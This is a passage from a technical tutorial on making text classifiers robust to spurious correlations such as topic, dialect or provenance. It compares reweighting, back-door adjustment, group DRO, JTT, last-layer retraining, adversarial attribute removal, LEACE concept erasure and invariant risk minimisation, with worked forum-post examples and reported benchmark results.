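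A control edit would help separate these effects. The developer could also rewrite the vacancy post as an equally formal complaint about a manager, which changes about as many words but keeps the topic. If the classifier's output shifts as much as it does when the post moves from careers to hobbies, the rewriting itself is probably responsible. If the output shifts only when the topic changes, the classifier relies on topic.

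## Can matching, balancing or reweighting the examples fix it?

If a classifier relies on topic, the most direct remedy is to change the training data so that topic no longer predicts the label. The developer can compare texts on the same topic, discard some of the common examples or give the rare ones more weight. These remedies use only existing texts, so they depend on the data containing exceptions, such as formal posts about hobbies.

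### Matching posts by conversation

Wegmann and colleagues trained the three versions of RoBERTa described in the previous section to recognise authors. The versions differed only in whether the other person's post came from anywhere, from the same subreddit or from the same conversation. All three used the same 210,000 starting posts, from 600 conversations in each of 100 subreddits, and no author appeared in both the training and the test data.

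Wegmann and colleagues used AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well each version recognised authors. AUC is the probability that the model rates a random same-author pair as more similar than a random different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Other author's post in training | Tested on random pairs | Same subreddit | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorship training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
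| Chosen at random | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| From the same subreddit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| From the same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The earlier rule that only checks whether two posts share a subreddit would score about 0.77 on random pairs. The model trained without any control scores highest on that test, but only 0.58 on pairs from the same conversation. Training on matched conversations instead lowers the score on random pairs by 8 points and raises it on the hardest pairs by 11.

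Matching by subreddit helped almost as much as matching by conversation on this measure, and it requires only the forum's name. Matching by conversation had a clearer advantage on the STEL-or-Content test from the previous section.

In the conversation version, however, every different-author pair shares a conversation, while only 27% of the same-author pairs do. Two posts from different conversations must therefore have the same author, so a model could do well by treating shared content as a sign of different authors. With perfect knowledge of the conversations, this rule would score roughly 0.87 on the matched test and about 0.37, below chance, on random pairs. The trained model scored 0.69 on the matched test and 0.71 on random pairs. Wegmann and colleagues conclude from these similar scores that it had not simply learned to penalise shared content. This is convincing, but a developer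 who copies the method should also choose same-author pairs that share a conversation as often as the different-author pairs do.

Posts from the same conversation can still differ in content that helps tell their authors apart. Wegmann and colleagues note that if one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably have different authors. To see what a model had learned from posts matched by conversation, they grouped nearly 15,000 posts into seven clusters using the model's representations. About 46% of same-author pairs fell in the same cluster, compared with 20% under random assignment. One cluster consisted mostly of posts without a final punctuation mark, and another of posts with curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. The shape of an apostrophe probably depends on the writer's phone or keyboard settings, which matching by conversation doesn't control for.

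### Reweighting the 1,000 posts

Many classification tasks have no natural match like a shared conversation. The developer can instead multiply the loss on each example by a weight. To make the label y independent of the attribute z, the weight is

$$w(y,z)=\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}$$

The numerator is the share of the data the group would make up if label and attribute were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually makes up. Formal careers posts make up 45% of the 1,000 forum posts, so each gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45, or about 0.56. Formal hobby posts make up 5%, so each gets a weight of 5. Informal hobby posts also get a weight of about 0.56 and informal careers posts a weight of 5, so each of the four groups has a total weight of 250.

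Topic then no longer predicts the label. In the earlier log-odds calculation, its term falls from 2.20 to zero, and the best classifier becomes the majority vote of the three style cues, with 84.4% accuracy in every group. On the original forums, this classifier loses the average accuracy that topic added, about eight points. Any method that stops a classifier from using topic causes a similar loss.

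Unequal weights also make the data less informative. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(w_1+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times 0.309+100\times 25}=360$$

The alternative is to discard posts at random from the larger groups until every group has 50, which leaves 200 in total.

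Reweighting and discarding both leave less usable data as the correlation gets stronger. Suppose labels and topics are each evenly split, and a share q of n posts follows the usual pairing of label and topic. Reweighting then gives an effective sample of 4nq(1 − q), while discarding posts to balance the groups leaves 2n(1 − q). With q at 0.99, 1,000 posts are worth about 40 after reweighting and 20 after discarding. By this measure, reweighting is therefore never worth more than twice as much as discarding.

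For large networks, discarding common posts may still work better than reweighting. Once a network fits every training post, the loss on each is close to zero, so multiplying it by 5 changes little. Reweighting also keeps all the common posts, so a network that uses topic still has to memorise fewer exceptions than one that uses style (100 against about 156, as calculated earlier). After discarding, a network that uses topic would still have to memorise 100 posts, but one that uses style only about 31.

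*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier. If the data contain enough extreme values, discarding examples to make the groups equal in size lowers the error on the worst group. The examples closest to a support vector machine's boundary determine where that boundary lies. A large group tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one, so unequal groups can distort the boundary.

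### Back-door adjustment

A developer can also keep the data as they are and adjust the predictions. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, describe a method that they had introduced a year earlier, based on back-door adjustment from causal inference:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z)$$

During training, the model receives the text's attribute as an extra input. The attribute is usually unknown for a new text, so the model computes a prediction for every possible value and averages the predictions, weighting each by how common that value was in the training data.

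Suppose a forum post has two formal style cues and one informal one. With the weights from the log-odds calculation, the model gives it a 96.4% chance of being formal if it is about careers and 25% if it is about hobbies. The training posts are split evenly between the two topics, so the adjusted probability is the average of these figures, 60.7%, whichever topic the post is about.

This works only if the model captures the effect of topic through the extra input. It could instead give weight to words like "salary", which carry the same information and remain in the text. Developers usually penalise large weights in such models, so they can encode the attribute as a large number, such as 10 instead of 1. The model can then use the attribute with a small weight, which incurs a smaller penalty than relying on the words.

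Landeiro and Culotta tested the method on 6,000 Twitter users, predicting whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. They sampled the users so that gender predicted the city strongly in the training data but only weakly in the test data. The adjustment raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85.

Often nobody has recorded the attribute, so the developer must predict it with another classifier. Errors in these predictions make the attribute look less correlated with the label than it is, and the adjustment is then too small. When Landeiro and Culotta assigned the wrong gender to 20% of the training users, the standard deviation of the F1 across different shifts rose from 0.028 to 0.062. Their correction first estimates the true correlation r from the observed one, r′:

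$$r=r'\sqrt{1+\frac{V_e}{V_z}}$$

V_e is the variance of the errors in the predicted attribute, and V_z is the variance of the attribute itself. The procedure then changes some of the predicted genders until their correlation with the city approaches this estimate.

With a gender classifier that had an F1 of 0.784, the correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.064 to 0.021, and the results came close to those obtained with the true genders. With a worse classifier, whose F1 was 0.557, the correction raised the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.124. A developer therefore needs a reasonably good classifier for the attribute and needs to know how good it is.

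The method also lowers scores when the correlation does not shift. On a second task, predicting whether Twitter users smoke, the two most robust versions scored about five points below the best alternative when gender and smoking were equally correlated in the training and test data.

### Clinical notes from two institutions

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied the adjustment to 4,405 extracts from medical notes. Some came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and the rest from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records. The label was whether a note documented drug abuse. This was true of 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes, so a classifier could use the wording typical of each institution to predict the label.

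The training set had 2,000 notes, in which half of the Washington notes and a fifth of the MIMIC notes were positive. These proportions varied across the test sets. The measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier ranks more positive notes above negative ones.

When the classifier used only which words each note contained, it scored between 0.90 and 0.94 across the shifts with the adjustment and between 0.87 and 0.95 without it. The adjustment raised scores by 0.02–0.04 when MIMIC supplied more of the positive notes in testing than in training, and lowered them by 0.01–0.02 when Washington supplied more.

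Ding and colleagues say that this asymmetry raises questions about when the method is suitable. The asymmetry arises because, as positive notes become more concentrated at Washington, the institution predicts the label better than it did in training, so a classifier that relies on the institution benefits. An adjustment makes a classifier less sensitive to shifts in either direction, which is an advantage only if the correlation is more likely to weaken or reverse than to strengthen.

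The benefit of adjustment also depends on how the model represents the text. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how steeply the score changed as the shift grew. With representations from Sentence-BERT, a small model that encodes whole sentences, adjustment reduced one such slope from 0.035 to 0.005. It made relatively little difference with those from the much larger Llama 2. Without adjustment, Llama 2's slopes were only slightly lower than those of the simple word lists, so a larger model alone did not solve the problem.

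### Group DRO: minimising the worst group's loss

The methods so far set the importance of each group in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts it during training according to how well the model is doing. Sagawa and colleagues, whose measurements on MultiNLI appeared in the opening section, replace the average loss with the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

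$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

The training procedure keeps a weight for each group of training examples. After each step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses and then updates the model more strongly on examples from those groups. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for new texts at test time.

Changing the objective isn't enough for a network that can memorise its training data, because it can get the loss close to zero in every group, which satisfies both the ordinary objective and the new one. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT fully on MultiNLI, group DRO reached 66.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. When they stopped training early, before the network could fit every example, group DRO reached 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%.

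Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with sampling every group equally often, which has the same aim as reweighting. For this comparison, they chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set used to choose between models. On MultiNLI, equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, ordinary training 66.4% and group DRO 77.7%. The smallest of the six groups is so rare that equal sampling repeats each of its examples about 23 times in a pass of the usual length. The researchers suggest that this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Equal sampling did much better on the two image tasks, scoring 88.0% on the birds and 83.3% on hair colour, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO.

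### JTT: learning from a first model's mistakes

Labelling the group of every training text is expensive. For the toxicity of comments, someone would have to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's errors to find the rare groups instead. Their method, JTT, first trains a model in the ordinary way for a short time and collects the set E of training examples that it gets wrong. It then trains a second model that counts those examples λ times:

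$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\;+\;\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Ideally, the first model trained on the forum data would use only topic, so its errors would be exactly the 100 exceptions. Setting λ to 9 would then give the exceptions as much total weight as the 900 common posts. In practice, the first model would also misclassify some common posts that are hard to classify or mislabelled. If it trained too long, it might memorise the exceptions and leave E empty, so the developer must choose when to stop training.

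Liu and colleagues found that a small validation set with group labels was essential for choosing the stopping point and λ. Averaged over four datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The worst-group gain closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

### Deep feature reweighting: retraining the last layer

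Deep feature reweighting is based on the observation that a network may learn the intended attribute but make little use of it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on the bird pictures. They trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird, with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. So the network could recognise the birds, perhaps partly because it had already trained on a large collection of photographs.

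The method keeps the network's representation h(x) fixed and learns new weights v for the last layer from m examples with equal groups:

$$\min_v\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(v\cdot h(x_j),\,y_j\big)$$

In the earlier representation, with one number for formality, f, and one for topic, t, the last layer might compute f + 3t. Topic doesn't help predict formality in balanced posts, so retraining the last layer on them might change the output to 3f + 0t. Only the balanced examples need group labels, and fitting one layer takes little time. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on examples the network had not trained on worked much better than reusing its training data.

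Retraining the last layer can't recover information the network has lost. In one experiment, each picture had an easy half, showing a digit, and a harder half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. A new last layer could still classify the harder half well when it showed other digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

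### How the methods compare

| Method | Where it needs the attribute or group |
|---|---|
| Reweighting or discarding | Every training example |
| Back-door adjustment | Every training example, though predictions may do |
| Group DRO | Every training example |
| JTT | A small validation set |
| Deep feature reweighting | A small balanced set |

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several remedies on CivilComments in 2026, using the automatically found patterns from the previous section to define the groups. The table gives accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

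| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Worst-group loss with a penalty on the representation | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Alongside a small model of the suspect patterns | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Alongside the small model, with reweighted examples | 64.7% | 61.8% |

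Retraining only the last layer worked best for both networks, though for RoBERTa it beat retraining the whole network by too little to matter. Reweighting the examples gave slightly worse results for the method that uses the small model. That method already discounts what the suspect patterns can predict, so the weights may have added noise without removing much more of the correlation.

The comparison includes a related method with a worst-group loss, but not group DRO itself. Ravuru and Srivastava left out JTT because BERT's error rate was only about 3%, too low for the method to work. Liu and colleagues stop the first model early, partly to avoid running out of errors, and they report that JTT beat ordinary training on CivilComments. The problem may therefore be how long the first model trained.

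The ranking also doesn't carry over to other tasks. Retraining the last layer lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer can't correct for syntactic patterns spread across three labels. Group DRO, which changes the whole network, raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by more than 11 points in Sagawa and colleagues' study.

Simpler methods may do as well as any of these. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared specialised methods with discarding or reweighting examples to balance the labels or the groups. Balancing matched the best methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. This seems to conflict with the failure of equal sampling on MultiNLI. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the 2021 result as depending on careful tuning, which may account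 for some of the difference.

Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. In the opening section's example, a developer who compared ordinary held-out scores would keep the classifier that uses topic. Comparing worst-group accuracy would lead the developer to choose the other classifier. A developer with little money for labelling should therefore spend it first on a validation set that contains enough of the rare groups. Even with 50 validation posts from a group, a classifier that gets 80% of them right has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

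### When the exceptions run out

None of these methods can balance a group that has no examples. If the forum data contained no formal hobby posts, the formula would divide by zero. The developer could train only on the careers posts, which come in both styles, but would have no formal hobby posts to test the classifier on. If informal careers posts were missing too, topic and formality would be perfectly correlated in the data. Deep feature reweighting can sometimes work with a training set that lacks a group, as the bird experiment suggests, but it still needs examples of that group to retrain the last layer. The developer would have to find the missing posts elsewhere or have someone write them.

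The number of groups also doubles with each binary attribute added. A binary label and ten binary attributes, such as topic, length, dialect and the presence of a link, make 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups. A set of 1,000 posts would leave at least 1,048 of them empty. Even 100,000 posts would average only about 49 per group, and many groups would have far fewer because the attributes are correlated.

An alternative is to balance each attribute against the label separately, which takes only 40 overlapping groups. The CivilComments measure does something similar, using 16 groups for its eight identities instead of 512. But two attributes can predict the label together even if neither does alone. Suppose the formal posts are all either long posts about careers or short posts about hobbies, and the informal posts are all either short posts about careers or long posts about hobbies. Length and topic could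 each be balanced against formality, but a classifier that used both could still classify every one of these posts correctly.

Attributes that nobody has named stay correlated with the label, and reweighting can strengthen those correlations. Suppose one lawyer wrote 20 of the 50 formal hobby posts. Before reweighting, those 20 posts are 4% of the formal posts. Afterwards, they carry 20% of the formal posts' weight, and the lawyer's favourite phrases become much stronger evidence of formality than they should be. Limiting the number of posts per author would help. Wegmann and colleagues sampled their posts so that prolific authors did not dominate, and no one supplied more than nine of the starting posts in the training set.

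Broad categories leave the same problem inside each group. If the formal hobby posts are mostly about wine and the informal ones mostly about video games, "vineyard" still predicts formality after the developer has balanced careers against hobbies. Finer categories reduce this but leave fewer posts in each group. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO could keep its worst-group accuracy high even with imperfectly specified groups. JTT can find exceptions to a correlation that nobody has named, because it only needs the first model to misclassify them, but the developer still chooses its settings using a validation set with named groups.

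Finally, reweighting doesn't correct biased labels, as the section on toxicity explained, and JTT could amplify the bias. If annotators have marked a harmless tweet as toxic and the first model correctly classifies it as harmless, JTT counts this as an error and gives the wrong label extra weight in the second round. Group DRO has a similar weakness, because a group with many wrong labels will tend to have a high loss and so get more weight in training.

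## Can the attribute be removed from what the model learns?

Matching and reweighting change how much each training example counts. Other methods leave the examples alone and change the representation, so that the part of the network that predicts the label can no longer extract the topic from it. These methods don't require examples in every group. But topic and label are still correlated, so a representation that predicts one well tends to contain information about the other.

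### Training against an adversary

Kumar and colleagues, whose native-language classifier relied on words like "Stockholm", divided the network into three parts. An encoder h turns each post into a representation. A classifier c predicts the writer's native language from the representation, and an adversary a predicts the topic from it. The encoder is trained to make the classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

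Nobody had labelled the posts by topic, so the researchers derived topics from the log-odds scores described earlier. Each post gets a probability distribution t over the native languages. It is high for Swedish if the post contains many words that are distinctive of Swedish speakers' posts. Training then alternates between two losses. The first trains the adversary alone:

$$\min_{a}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathrm{CE}\big(a(h(x_i)),\,t_i\big)$$

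The second trains the encoder and the classifier:

$$\min_{c,\,h}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(c(h(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(a(h(x_i)),\,U\big)\Big]$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and U is the uniform distribution over topics. The last term is lowest when the adversary gives every topic the same probability.

The researchers first trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way, which filled the representation with topic information. They then froze the encoder and trained the adversary to predict the topic from the representation, froze the adversary and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail, and repeated these two steps.

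With a single adversary, this didn't work. The adversary's output was uniform after each round, but it recovered the topics accurately as soon as it trained again, because the encoder had only changed how it encoded the topic. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary in every round, kept the old ones, and picked one at random for each step of the encoder's training, so that the encoder had to prevent all of them from recovering the topic.

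They compared this with two variants. One took its topics from LDA, a standard method that groups words that occur together into topics. The other used gradient reversal, which trains all the parts at once and flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before passing it to the encoder. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score about 9 on the essays and 10 on Reddit.

| Training | Essays, familiar questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
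|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Pool of adversaries, log-odds topics | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |
| Pool of adversaries, LDA topics | 59.1 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Hand-picked style features only | 55.3 | 50.9 | 21.2 | 18.5 |

On the essays, the method gained two points on new questions and lost almost nothing on familiar ones. On Reddit, it beat the variants but not ordinary training, even on the unrelated forums, where a classifier that ignores topic should have the advantage. It beat ordinary training only after the researchers masked topical words in the test posts. With 20 words masked per language, it scored 38.7% on the Europe-related forums and 21.6% on the others, compared with 32.8% and 21.0% for ordinary training.

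The method made the classifier depend less on those words but didn't make it more accurate on new forums. One possible reason is that the unrelated forums don't reverse the correlation. Swedes probably mention Sweden more often than other people do wherever they post, so a classifier that uses the word still benefits. The dependence also didn't disappear completely. The words that most influenced the new classifier's predictions were mostly function words such as "the" and "of", but they still included "Romania", "Greece" and "Finland".

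### Removing dialect from a hate-speech classifier

Xia and colleagues adapted the method to the tweets from the toxicity section. The label was hate speech or offensive language, and the adversary was trained to predict whether a tweet was in African American English (AAE). Because there was only one attribute to hide, a single adversary worked as well as several.

On the larger collection, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier flagged as offensive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and accuracy over all tweets fell by about one point. On the smaller collection, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the test data, in which annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets as toxic. That left only 49 harmless ones, so few that the 4-point rise is nearly meaningless. But they also ran the classifier on 20,000 other tweets associated with African American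 users, which they assumed to be harmless, and the rate rose slightly on those too, from 23.7% to 24.3%. A better explanation may be that dialect and label almost coincide in this collection, so the encoder can't remove information about dialect without also removing information about the label.

The training curves support the same conclusion. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, depending on the collection, and accuracy on hate speech dropped sharply if training continued beyond a certain point. Hiding the dialect, like reweighting, does not correct wrong labels.

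### Can a new classifier recover the attribute?

An attribute can remain in an encoder's representations even when the adversary trained to detect it performs at chance level. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emoji, with an adversary that tried to tell African American English from standard English. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network, with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same tweets, to predict the dialect from the representations. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never processed.

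They tried stronger adversaries and more of them, and repeated the experiment on data in which dialect was correlated with sentiment.

| Data | Encoder trained with | Sentiment accuracy | Dialect recovered by new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | No adversary | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| Uncorrelated | One adversary | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| Uncorrelated | Five adversaries | 63.8% | 54.8% |
| Correlated | No adversary | 79.5% | 73.5% |
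| Correlated | One adversary | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| Correlated | Five adversaries | 71.5% | 58.6% |

Adversarial training removed much, but never all, of the information about dialect. On the correlated data, a larger adversary left more of this information in place. Using ten adversaries at once prevented the encoder from learning the sentiment task. Elazar and Goldberg traced part of the remaining dialect information to rare words, which may occur too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

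The 56% figure is a failure if the goal is to keep a writer's background private. It is less serious if the goal is to stop a classifier from using a shortcut, because a network can encode an attribute without using it. Even then, a developer can't take the adversary's score as evidence of success. Kumar and colleagues' masking test is better evidence for that goal because it measures what happens to the predictions.

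### Linear erasure

Some later methods edit a finished representation instead of training networks against each other. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the directions in the representation that the classifier used, and repeats the process with a new classifier. Each deletion can also remove useful information. *LEACE* (2023) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's representations. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for the paper's own method, but a linear classifier could still do better than always choosing the most common part of speech.

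LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) rests on the theorem that the average representation is the same for every value of an attribute if and only if no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. The proof in one direction is short. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss on the careers posts is at least its loss on their average representation. If careers and hobby posts have the same average, the classifier can do no better than if every post had that average as its representation.

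LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change. For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a}\;a$$

Here x is the representation of one text, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the representations, and the vector a holds the covariance of each number in the representation with the attribute.

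The researchers tested this on short biographies by removing gender from BERT's representations and then predicting each person's profession. Linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158.

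### Erasing topic from the 1,000 posts

The forum example shows what erasure can cost. Take the earlier representation with one number for formality, f, and one for topic, t. Let t be 1 for careers and −1 for hobbies. Let f average 1 for formal posts and −1 for informal ones, with enough random noise (normally distributed) that a cut-off at zero classifies 85% of the posts in every group correctly. Because 90% of the posts follow the usual pairing, the covariance of f and t is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The formula then gives

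$$r(f,t)=(f-0.8\,t,\;0)$$

It deletes t, as intended, but also subtracts from f the part of formality that the topic predicts. If it left f unchanged, a linear classifier could still use formality to guess the topic.

| Group | Posts | Average f | Average after erasure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, careers | 450 | 1 | 0.2 | 85% | 58% |
| Formal, hobbies | 50 | 1 | 1.8 | 85% | 97% |
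| Informal, careers | 50 | −1 | −1.8 | 85% | 97% |
| Informal, hobbies | 450 | −1 | −0.2 | 85% | 58% |

Overall accuracy drops from 85% to 62% on the original forums and to 78% on a test set with four equal groups. Deleting t would have kept it at 85% on both. The damage grows with the correlation between topic and formality, and if the two always went together, the removal would erase both.

A developer could avoid the damage by using the weights from the previous section, which make topic and formality independent, to calculate the covariances. The formula would then delete t and leave f unchanged. However, this requires the same rare posts as reweighting.

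The example also shows that the guarantee covers the loss but not accuracy. Suppose f had no noise, so that every post sat exactly at its group's average. After erasure, careers posts and hobby posts would both average zero, but 90% of the careers posts would be above zero and 90% of the hobby posts below it. A cut-off at zero would still identify the topic 90% of the time, because accuracy, unlike the loss, does not count the few large errors heavily. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not cover measures based on ranking either.

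A nonlinear rule could do even better, because every post between 0 and 1 or below −1 is about careers and every other post is about hobbies. Any later network layers can learn rules like this from the erased representation. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all nonlinear classifiers would damage the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

### Equal overall or equal within each label

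*Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts LEACE's guarantee, which holds over all the data, with one that holds separately for each value of the label. For the forum classifier, the second guarantee would require careers and hobby posts to have the same average within formal posts and within informal posts. The number f already meets this condition, so only t needs to be removed. The distinction may also explain the biographies result, because the gap compares women and men in the same profession, whereas LEACE equalises their averages only across all professions together.

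Another method, SPLINCE, keeps LEACE's overall guarantee but preserves the covariance between the representation and the label. In the two-number example, SPLINCE would only multiply f − 0.8t by a constant, so a classifier trained on the result would be no more accurate.

Veitch and colleagues' penalties for counterfactual invariance involve the same choice between comparisons. To keep a classifier from responding to the attribute, they add a penalty to the loss for how much predictions differ between values of the attribute, either over all texts or among texts with the same label. The causal structure determines which comparison is right.

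In one structure, the label comes first and shapes the text, as when a writer decides to be formal and then writes the post. An invariant classifier can use only the parts of the post that the topic doesn't influence. These parts still correlate with the topic, because formal writers in the data write more often about careers. Among posts with the same label, though, they are unrelated to the topic, so the classifier's predictions should match across topics within each label. The opening section's formality reader meets this condition for formal posts, calling 85% of them formal on both topics. Overall, it calls 78% of careers posts and 22% of hobby posts formal, so a penalty on the overall difference would penalize it for a shortcut it doesn't use.

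In another structure, the text comes before the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Suppose the reviewer's sentiment is correlated with the votes only because both depend on the kind of product. The parts of a review that sentiment doesn't influence are then equally common in positive and negative reviews, so predictions for the two groups should match overall. If the correlation instead arose from selection, because the site published some combinations of sentiment and votes more often than others, predictions should again be compared within each label, provided that the correlation is purely spurious.

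A developer who misjudges the structure will penalise the wrong difference. A classifier that shows the right pattern may still not be invariant to the attribute, because it can respond to the attribute in opposite ways on different texts, and these effects can cancel out on average.

### Keeping what holds in every source

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, doesn't need anyone to name or label the attribute. The developer divides the training data by source, and the method favours relations between text and label that are equally reliable in all of them. The practical version minimises

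$$\sum_{e}\left[R^{e}(f)+\lambda\left(\left.\frac{d}{dw}R^{e}(w\cdot f)\right|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

R^e is the average loss in source e, f is the classifier's output in log-odds, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w scales the classifier's confidence. If the confidence is right for a source, changing w slightly doesn't lower the loss there, and the penalty is zero.

Suppose topic matches formality in 70% of the posts on one forum and 90% on another. A classifier that uses only topic, with its confidence set to the pooled rate of 80% (log-odds of 1.39), is too confident on the first forum and not confident enough on the second. Its total loss over the two forums is 1.00, and its penalty is about 3.8 when λ is 100. A style cue that is right 75% of the time on both forums gives a higher loss, 1.12, but no penalty. IRM would therefore lead to a classifier that uses the style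 cue, although ordinary training would lead to one that uses topic.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on the datasets described earlier, in which they built the same kind of correlation through three causal structures. They froze DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and trained only a linear layer on top. The table gives percentage accuracy on test texts that kept the training correlation and on those that reversed it.

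| Source of the correlation | Texts | Kept: ordinary | Kept: IRM | Reversed: ordinary | Reversed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces attribute | Book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label produces attribute | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label produces attribute | Film plots | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Common cause | Book reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Common cause | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
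| Common cause | Film plots | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | Film plots | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the correlation reversed and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 when it didn't. The gains appeared in all three structures, so a developer may not need to know which structure applies to use IRM, as they would with the penalties for counterfactual invariance.

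These conditions are favourable, however. The shortcut was a planted word or, in the selection tests, a feature such as length that the researchers tied to the label. They also chose λ by accuracy on reversed data, which a developer wouldn't normally have. For the common cause, the results of that search conflict with the table. Ordinary training scored between 73.8% and 87.5% on reversed data in the search and beat IRM at every setting, although the paper's text states that IRM always won. The three gains for the common cause are therefore less certain than the other six.

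The method also depends on the correlation varying in strength across sources, because otherwise the penalty can't distinguish it from a reliable relation. Small differences were often enough in these experiments, and larger ones helped more. When the label produces the text, the share of each label must also stay the same across sources, because a change in that share alters the best prediction for a given text. Freezing DistilBERT also matters because, as with group DRO, a large network that fits every training example can satisfy the penalty while still relying on the shortcut.

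Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. In the first, Grunenwald and colleagues predicted professions from biographies. They resampled the biographies so that the person's gender matched the usual gender of the profession in 99% of one training source, 80% of the other and none of the test set. IRM raised average accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. To make gender a strong enough shortcut, though, the researchers had to give a quarter of the training texts the wrong label.

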